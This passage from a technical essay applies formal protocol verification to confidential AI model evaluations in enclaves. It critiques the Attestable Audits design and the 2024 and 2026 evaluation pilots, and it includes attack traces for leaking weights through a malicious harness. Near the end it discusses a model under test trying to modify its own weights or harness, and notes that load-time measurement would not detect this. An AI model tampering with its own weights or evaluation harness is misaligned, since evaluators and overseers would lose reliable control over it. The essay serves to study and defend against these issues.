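  weights(eval(m, leaky, t)) = m.
```

Now an attacker who receives `eval(M, leaky, T)` can apply `weights` and obtain M. If D's process doesn't check the measurement, the attacker can get D to send M to an enclave running `leaky`, and `query attacker(M)` becomes false. If D checks for the agreed harness, the query is true again, so this addition lets the query test D's check.

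A symbolic verifier can't test the agreed harness itself. The attacker can't extract the weights from `eval(M, H, T)` only because the modeller wrote no equation for H. If the real H put the weights into the low digits of a score, the ProVerif file and the proof would be the same. A proof of weight secrecy therefore assumes that the result R doesn't contain the weights. Someone has to establish that by reading H and limiting the size of R.

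The same symbol exaggerates other leaks. Without equations, `eval(M, H, T0)` and `eval(M, H, T1)` are always different, so in the formal model D can confirm a guess of the test from R alone, whereas many tests could produce a real score of 61 out of 100. If `weaksecret T` fails because of R, the modeller learns that D can compare scores, but not how many possible tests would remain after the comparison.

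### Bits, chances and minutes

A limit in bits is also a hyperproperty, but refuting it takes more than two runs. To refute the claim that R has at most N possible values, you need N + 1 runs with different results. The number correct out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so refuting that limit would take 1,002 runs. An equivalence in ProVerif or Tamarin compares only two versions, so neither tool can express this limit. With an opaque `eval`, the number of possible results would be unlimited anyway.

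Averages pose the same difficulty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service that must keep its mean response time under one second over all its runs. One slow run doesn't violate this requirement if slow runs are rare. An honest average score is a similar goal, and a symbolic verifier has no probabilities from which to calculate it. As Moustafa and colleagues note about ProVerif, the symbolic approach also doesn't consider the probability of breaking the cryptography. The formal model can include or omit an attack that succeeds one time in a thousand, but it can't represent those odds.

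Both tools represent time only as an order of events. The claim `#k < #j` means that one event came before another, and ProVerif's time variables also express only order. The tools can therefore check that the enclave made its key after E chose a nonce, but they can't express how long the host had to extract the key.

Symbolic verifiers also cannot express resistance to side channels, for a related reason. In *Symbolic Models for Isolated Execution Environments*, Jacomme, Kremer and Scerri (2017) place timing attacks on enclaves outside the scope of Dolev-Yao models. They would handle these attacks at a lower level, where the formal model includes the processor's behaviour.

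Ordinary testing is better suited than a symbolic verifier to finding scoring mistakes. Both tools support natural numbers, which are enough for a run counter and could also count correct answers. But the symbolic model would have to specify which answers are correct, and a neural network's answers aren't terms governed by a few equations. E can instead check the scoring by running H on a public model and a small test with known scores.

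Liskij and colleagues had to divide their work along these lines. Their tokens identify a hospital's computer as protected under the law of war. They used Tamarin to prove that nobody can use a token to identify a different computer as protected. They used a statistical analysis for the goal that checking a token reveals nothing else about the computer, and they analyzed the system by hand for the goal that nobody can detect the check. The second and third goals resemble E's goal of keeping T secret from a host that watches everything the machine does.

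### Both parties or neither

*Fair exchange* means that each party gets what it is owed or neither gets anything. For D and E, it would mean that D can't read a bad score and keep it from E. This is a claim about single runs, but of a different kind. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish *safety* (something bad never happens) from *liveness* (something good eventually happens). Their example of liveness is guaranteed service, in which every request eventually gets a response.

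ProVerif and Tamarin find attacks that are finite traces, and a finite trace can't refute a liveness claim such as "E eventually gets R", because R might still arrive later. A Dolev-Yao attacker can also drop every message forever, which makes the claim false for every protocol. Checking that a formal model can run to completion shows only that some run delivers R, not that every run does.

A liveness claim therefore needs an assumption about message delivery. In 2017, Michael Backes and colleagues extended SAPIC, a tool that translates process descriptions into Tamarin's rules, so that it could prove such claims for fair exchange protocols. They assumed that honest parties don't stop halfway and that some channels eventually deliver messages.

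The alternative is to prove the safety part and leave delivery as an explicit assumption. Blanchet and colleagues list a certified email protocol among those that people have verified with correspondences. Certified email is a fair exchange, because the sender wants a receipt if the recipient gets to read the message. For an evaluation, the enclave could encrypt R for the operator of a public log and send it to nobody else. D and E would both read the score there. The safety part is then an ordinary trace claim:

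```
All s R #i. DevAccepts(s, R) @i ==> Ex #j. Logged(s, R) @j & #j < #i
```

If D has the score, the log has it too. The host can still stop the enclave's message from reaching the log, but then D doesn't learn the score either. E has to trust the log's operator to keep the log available and not to tell D the score in advance. This doesn't contradict the proof by Pass and colleagues that a single enclave can't guarantee fairness, because the design adds a third party.

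### How to model the enclave

So far the enclave has been a process that follows H and signs evidence with ak. Jacomme and colleagues leave out the signature and the key. Their enclave produces a report, a term that ties a message x to a *location* l, and anyone can check it:

check(report(x, l), l) = x

The location stands for the program. Binding the report to the program itself would require a verifier that can pass programs as data, and the team knew of no protocol verifier that could. In the example protocol, the location would be the measurement m, and the start evidence would become `report(<start, pk(k), cM, cT, nD, nE>, m)`.

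The attacker may produce any report for any location that isn't on the trusted list. Only the agreed program can produce reports for the trusted location. These rules give the attacker at least as much power as someone who runs their own software in genuine enclaves. The modeller doesn't have to specify that software, because the attacker can already produce every report it could issue. If the modeller leaves out D's check of the location, the verifier finds the attack in which a rented enclave receives M.

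One of the team's case studies resembles an evaluation that sends its items one at a time. A user sends inputs to a remote program, which returns each output with a report on all inputs and outputs so far. The user keeps the same list and compares it with each report. The goal is that the user never accepts a sequence that no enclave produced. If each report covered only the latest output, the host could present an answer from one point in the test as the answer from another.

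The team added reports to SAPIC and also analyzed a key exchange, a licensing scheme and a one-time password scheme. The abstraction keeps the proofs small, but it has no attestation key and, in its basic form, no chips. A modeller has to add the key to express E's exception for a stolen ak, and add chips to distinguish two machines running H.

The Tamarin model in *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn, 2023) includes Intel's root key, each machine's certificate and identifier, and the key that signs evidence. The attacker can run enclaves of their choice and take the keys of any machine except those used in the session under analysis. The proofs cover any number of participants and sessions. The team also used the protocol to generate reports that tie a machine-learning model to the data and method that produced it.

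This version suits a claim in which E accepts only listed chips, since a theft from another machine shouldn't matter. Because their enclave keeps all its state in memory, Antonino and colleagues assume that the attacker can't roll it back or clone it. The same assumption could apply to a single run of the example protocol, but not to a count of runs.

Both approaches assume that the hardware isolates the enclave. Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017) examine that assumption in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*. They define an idealised enclave platform and give machine-checked proofs that it provides integrity, confidentiality and correct measurement. They then prove that formal models of Intel's SGX and of Sanctum, a research processor from MIT, behave like the ideal platform against certain kinds of attacker. A manufactured chip can still have flaws that are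 missing from its formal model, and these can break the isolation.

### Proofs about real cryptography

A *computational* proof drops the assumption of perfect cryptography. Messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any algorithm, possibly randomized, that runs in a reasonable time. The proof shows that the attacker's chance of success is negligible, usually by showing that a successful attacker could also break a signature or encryption scheme that is widely believed to be secure.

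CryptoVerif automates part of this work. According to opam's *CryptoVerif* page, the tool proves secrecy, correspondences and the indistinguishability of two games, and can calculate the attacker's probability of success. ProVerif and CryptoVerif accept some queries in the same form, so a modeller can look for logical flaws first with ProVerif, which is faster. A computational model could also express a limit on leakage in bits, because its results have a length and its attackers have a probability of success. It would still need a description of what H computes.

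In *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first machine-checked proof of this kind for attestation. They use SSProve, a library for cryptographic arguments in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof compares a real game, in which a verifier checks signatures in the usual way, with an ideal game, in which the verifier accepts a signature only if the signer really produced it for that message. An attacker who can tell the two games apart has found a forgery.

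The team proves that forging evidence is no easier than forging signatures. Symbolic verifiers assume that nobody can do either. The proof therefore supports one step in D's and E's claims, from a valid signature to a genuine statement by the hardware. It doesn't cover the choice of nonces, the comparison of measurements with the agreed H, or a stolen ak.

It also leaves the signatures themselves unproved. Zain and colleagues tried to prove a concrete signature scheme secure in the same framework and found that they couldn't. Their definition requires the two games to be perfectly indistinguishable:

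|Pr[attacker outputs 1 in the real game] − Pr[attacker outputs 1 in the ideal game]| = 0

Textbook definitions allow a negligible difference, which probably explains the difficulty, because an attacker can always guess a signature at random. With 256-bit signatures and one valid signature per message, the guess succeeds with probability 2^−256, which is nonzero but far too small to matter to D or E.

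## The goals applied to a published protocol and to the 2026 pilot

The claims are easiest to try on a design whose authors wrote down both their goals and the enclave's program. Schnabl and colleagues did both in *Attestable Audits*. Their design has three steps, each in a new enclave:

1. Prepare (optional). The developer sends the enclave a model. The enclave quantizes it, returns the smaller copy and signs the hashes of both.
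2. Audit. The developer uploads the copy, and an auditor uploads secret audit code and data. The enclave runs the audit and publishes the score with a signed statement.
3. Inference. The developer loads the model into another enclave, where users send it prompts. Each answer comes with a signed statement containing the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The statements from the first two steps go into a public log. The auditor has the role of E, and the audit data is T. The harness H consists of a public base image, which the measurement covers, and the audit code, which arrives later. The auditor shows this code to a regulator but not to the developer.

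The prototype runs a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which limit it to CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which cover multiple-choice knowledge, summarization and toxic answers. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU without an enclave. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of CPU cores without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. By these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the figure at 21.7 times in their introduction and conclusion, but that is the ratio for the CPU without an enclave. They expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

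### Six informal goals as claims

| Goal | What it requires | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|
| G1, model verifiability | The evidence contains hashes of the weights and code | Result integrity, for M |
| G2, audit verifiability | The output belongs to an approved version of the audit | Result integrity, for H and T |
| G3, confidentiality | The weights and the audit data stay secret | Secrecy of M and of T |
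| G4, transparency | The base image, build steps and hashes are public | None |
| G5, statelessness | No trace of one session remains in the next | None |
| G6, output verifiability | Users can check which model answered them | Currency, for a single answer |

A verifier can't check G3 as it stands, because "confidentiality" could mean derivability secrecy, resistance to guessing or strong secrecy. The weights need only derivability secrecy. The audit data may need more, but the plain hash published under G4 lets anyone confirm a guess at it. Publishing a commitment instead would satisfy both goals.

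Otherwise, G4 concerns the symbolic model's assumption that D and E have the right value of m. They can compute m themselves because the build steps are public.

G5 would be an equivalence claim. A later user must not be able to tell whether an earlier user sent prompt p0 or p1, which a modeller could write as `choice[p0, p1]` in the first session. The proof would be easy but of little value, because the formal model gives each session a new enclave process and so already assumes that new enclaves start empty.

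G6 goes further than most designs, because it connects the audit to the product. Leaving out the exceptions for stolen keys, the claim is:

```
All hM p x R #i. UserAccepts(hM, p, x, R) @i ==>
  Ex M T #j #k. Audited(quant(M), T, R) @j & Answered(M, p, x) @k
    & hM = h(M) & #j < #k & #k < #i
```

If a user accepts answer x to prompt p, then the model with hash hM produced that answer, and an enclave had already audited a quantized copy of that model, with R as the resulting score. If D replaces the model after the audit, users can see the change in the next answer they receive.

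None of the six goals covers the earlier claims about recent evidence, separate runs, agreement between developer and auditor, or the amount that R may reveal. Schnabl and colleagues also exclude attacks that only block the service, so fair exchange is outside their scope.

### Three slips in the listings

The appendix of the June 2025 version contains the enclave's program for each step. Three of its lines differ from the prose or from their evident intent. A verifier checks the lines as written, including slips that a human reader would correct without noticing.

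The first is on line 14 of Algorithm 1, the preparation step. The developer makes a symmetric key w (k in the paper) and sends it to the enclave inside a ciphertext c, together with the encrypted model. According to the prose, the enclave encrypts the quantized copy with the same symmetric key. In the listing it uses c, which everyone on the network has seen. With `senc` for symmetric encryption and `sdec` for decryption, the attack is:

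```
out(net, <c, senc(M, w)>)                 the developer sends the model
out(net, senc(quant(M), c))               the enclave returns the copy
sdec(senc(quant(M), c), c) = quant(M)     the attacker decrypts the copy
```

D's secrecy claim fails for `quant(M)` but holds for M, so a modeller who checked only M would miss the attack. Replacing c with w fixes the mistake. An honest developer would probably discover it first, since w doesn't decrypt what the enclave sends back. ProVerif would also reject the line if the modeller had declared keys and ciphertexts as different types.

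On line 11 of Algorithm 2, the audit step, the enclave decrypts the developer's ciphertext c1 a second time, when it should decrypt the auditor's ciphertext c2 to get the auditor's key. It then tries to decrypt the audit with the developer's key, which fails, so an honest run never produces a result. Claims about results that an honest auditor accepts would therefore be vacuous.

A check for one complete run should catch this, but only if it requires an honest auditor's event as well as an enclave that computes R. A dishonest developer knows the key in c1 and can use it to encrypt an audit of their own. The enclave then accepts both uploads and scores the developer's model on the developer's test. If the check requires only that some enclave computes R, the verifier will find this run and report success. Replacing c1 with c2 repairs the protocol.

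The third slip is on line 17 of the same algorithm, where the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the audit but not R, which it publishes separately two lines later. The omission is clearly unintended, because in the prose the statement binds both hashes to R, and its name in the listing has an arrow pointing to R. As printed, the algorithm fails to provide result integrity because the host can publish any score alongside the genuine signature.

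The false score also reaches the inference step. The inference enclave downloads the audit statement from the log and later signs R together with each answer. If the audit statement doesn't contain R, the enclave has to get R from an unsigned source, and users then receive the enclave's valid signature on a score that the host invented. Adding R to line 17 and having the inference enclave take R only from the signed statement would fix this.

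### What remains after the corrections

Correcting the three lines leaves several claims false. One reason, which Schnabl and colleagues mention, is that the listings omit replay prevention. The start evidence has no nonce, so recentness fails. The result statement has neither a nonce nor the enclave's public key, so if a model gets the same score twice on the same audit, the two statements have the same contents and the auditor can't tell a second run from a copy of the first. Non-injective agreement on the hashes and R holds, but injective agreement doesn't. Both statements need nD, nE and `pk(k)`.

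A more serious gap is that the start evidence contains only the public key. D sends M without knowing which audit will run on it, and the listing has no step in which the enclave checks who uploaded the audit. Once line 11 is correct, anyone on the network can supply one. If `leaky` is audit code that copies the weights into its result, and t is any test data, the attack is:

```
enclave to developer     sign(<m, pk(k)>, ak)
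developer to enclave     M, encrypted for pk(k)
attacker to enclave      leaky and t, encrypted for pk(k)
enclave to the public    eval(M, leaky, t) = M
```

The signature and measurement are correct, so all of D's checks pass. The sandbox around the audit code doesn't restrict what the code returns. Schnabl and colleagues describe R as a single aggregated result, but in their description the audit code produces that aggregate and the enclave doesn't enforce it.

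D's secrecy claim therefore fails in any formal model where the attacker can write audit code and read the weights from `leaky`'s result. D can't read the audit code, because the auditor wants to keep it secret. Two additions to the public base image would fix this. The image could contain the regulator's public key and reject any audit without the regulator's signature, which would also define "approved" in G2 precisely. It could also reduce R to a whole number between 0 and 500, so that a malicious audit could extract at most nine bits per run. The start evidence should also contain a commitment to the audit, so that D and the auditor know they have joined the same run.

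The inference step also has a gap. Its enclave downloads one statement that links M to a quantized copy and another that links a quantized copy to a score. It then compares the loaded model with a "model hash", but the listing doesn't specify which statement the hash comes from or check that both statements concern the same copy. A developer could deploy an unsafe model with its genuine preparation statement and a safer model's audit statement. Users could notice the mismatch because the start evidence includes both statements, but having the enclave compare them is more reliable.

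Because of G5, the enclave can't count earlier audits, so the count has to come from the public log. The enclave publishes start evidence before each audit, but this evidence doesn't identify the model or the test. It should include the commitments to both, so that the log identifies the model and test even for runs that the host stops.

A developer can raise its score by repeating a run and choosing the best result. The team ran the same 4-bit model on three processor configurations and got MMLU scores of 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent, which differ, they believe, because of random sampling. Choosing the best of these three runs would gain a developer 1.7 percentage points over the average.

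This variation also complicates a suggestion for reducing trust in any one manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that readers can decide later whose signature they trust. They note that this helps integrity but harms secrecy. For two vendors with attestation keys ak1 and ak2, and a reader who requires both signatures, the exceptions are:

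| Claim | Holds unless the attacker has stolen |
|---|---|
| Result integrity | ak1 and ak2 |
| Secrecy of M and T | ak1 or ak2 |

The reader can't require the two scores to be identical, though, and has to accept a difference of a few points.

The threat model includes an attacker with physical access to the host and control of it, but Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that the parties have to trust Amazon as the hardware vendor. On Nitro, Amazon also operates the machines, so the prototype can protect M and T from a dishonest customer who rents the machine, but not from Amazon as a whole.

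### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot

The same question about the host arises in the pilots. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2 on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that agreeing on and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the code and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The trial had no real secrets to protect, but it had a neutral host. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked its evidence.

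In the August 2026 pilot, the model and the test prompts were real secrets, and Google both developed and hosted the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on Google Cloud, in an enclave with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. AVERI tested it with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered hazards such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons, and according to Trask and colleagues, no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

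The participants' public accounts contain no formal claims, but most of their promises correspond to one:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| E never derives M | Stated | Isaac and colleagues: the evaluator can't see the weights |
| D never derives T | Stated | The same account for prompts, and OpenMined for prompts and responses |
| D can't tell T0 from T1 | Absent | No account mentions guessing, message lengths or timing |
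| D and E agree on the code | Stated | The enclave runs only code that both have approved |
| The evidence is recent | Stated | It contains a nonce from the party checking it |
| The connection ends in the enclave | Stated | The evidence contains a key that the enclave made at startup |
| The enclave is on a particular chip | Absent | The accounts identify the cloud service but no machine |
| R comes from M, H and T | Implied | Trask and colleagues promise that the enclave runs the agreed program |
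| M is the model in the product | Implied | All accounts name the model, but none includes a commitment to its weights |
| R reveals only a limited amount | Implied | The parties choose who receives R, but the accounts set no limit on its size |
| Readers can count the runs | Absent | Both parties approve each computation, but no account mentions a public log |
| Both parties get R or neither does | Absent | The party that launches the enclave can switch it off |

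The stated claims are weaker than they look, because Trask and colleagues mostly describe a general design that the pilot didn't fully achieve. In that design, any code that E can't read calls only approved functions. But removing all of Google's proprietary functions from the code that runs Gemini would have taken too much engineering, so some of that code was neither inspected nor automatically checked, which AVERI knew and accepted.

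E's secrecy claim assumes that the attacker controls D, but some of D's unread code was inside the enclave with the decrypted prompts. Restrictions on the enclave's outgoing messages could still stop malicious code from leaking the prompts, and nothing in the accounts suggests that Google's code was malicious. But the promise that Google can't see the prompts depends on either those restrictions or Google's honesty.

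E also had no independent way to compute the expected measurement. In the general design, anyone can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hash. The pilot's operating system has public source code, and outsiders have validated its build process, but each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. But Google's services signed the pilot's evidence, so Google could have broken those guarantees without Intel's help.

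It is also unclear whether the parties approved the code before or after uploading their secrets. MINT Research, summarizing AVERI's report, writes that they approved it before the prompts and weights entered the enclave. In the seven steps that Trask and colleagues list, the parties upload their secrets in the fifth step and approve each other's code in the sixth. If the upload comes first, E's secrecy depends on PySyft, OpenMined's software inside the enclave, to keep the prompts away from the other party's code until both parties have approved. That may be safe, since each party checks the evidence for PySyft first. Still, the 2024 trial transferred the secrets only after approval, which requires less trust and has no downside.

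Another difference is that H generated only responses, not a signed score, and AVERI's staff graded them outside the enclave. A proof of result integrity for this run would cover the responses but not the grades, so an outside reader would have to trust AVERI for the grades. The accounts don't mention a signed statement that ties the responses to hashes of the model and the prompts. Adding one would let AVERI prove later which responses it had graded.

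The host may also learn something from the lengths of encrypted responses. When Schnabl and colleagues tested their model on toxic prompts, the response lengths fell into two groups, and the short responses were mostly refusals. A host that could see the length of each encrypted response could therefore estimate how often the model refused. Google may not have been able to see individual lengths, but padding every response to the same length would rule out this leak.

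AVERI had to trust Google's claim that the weights were those of the model in its product. Without a published commitment to the weights, an evaluator can still mix harmless public questions into the test and compare the responses with the product's. This could expose a crude substitution, but not one that changes only the answers to dangerous questions.

Trask and colleagues also suggest a future use that their mechanism doesn't support. They speculate that if a model under test tried to change its own weights or harness, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. But the hardware measures software only as it loads, so a later change wouldn't affect the hash. To stop such a model, H has to make its weights and code read-only, or keep checking them while the test runs.
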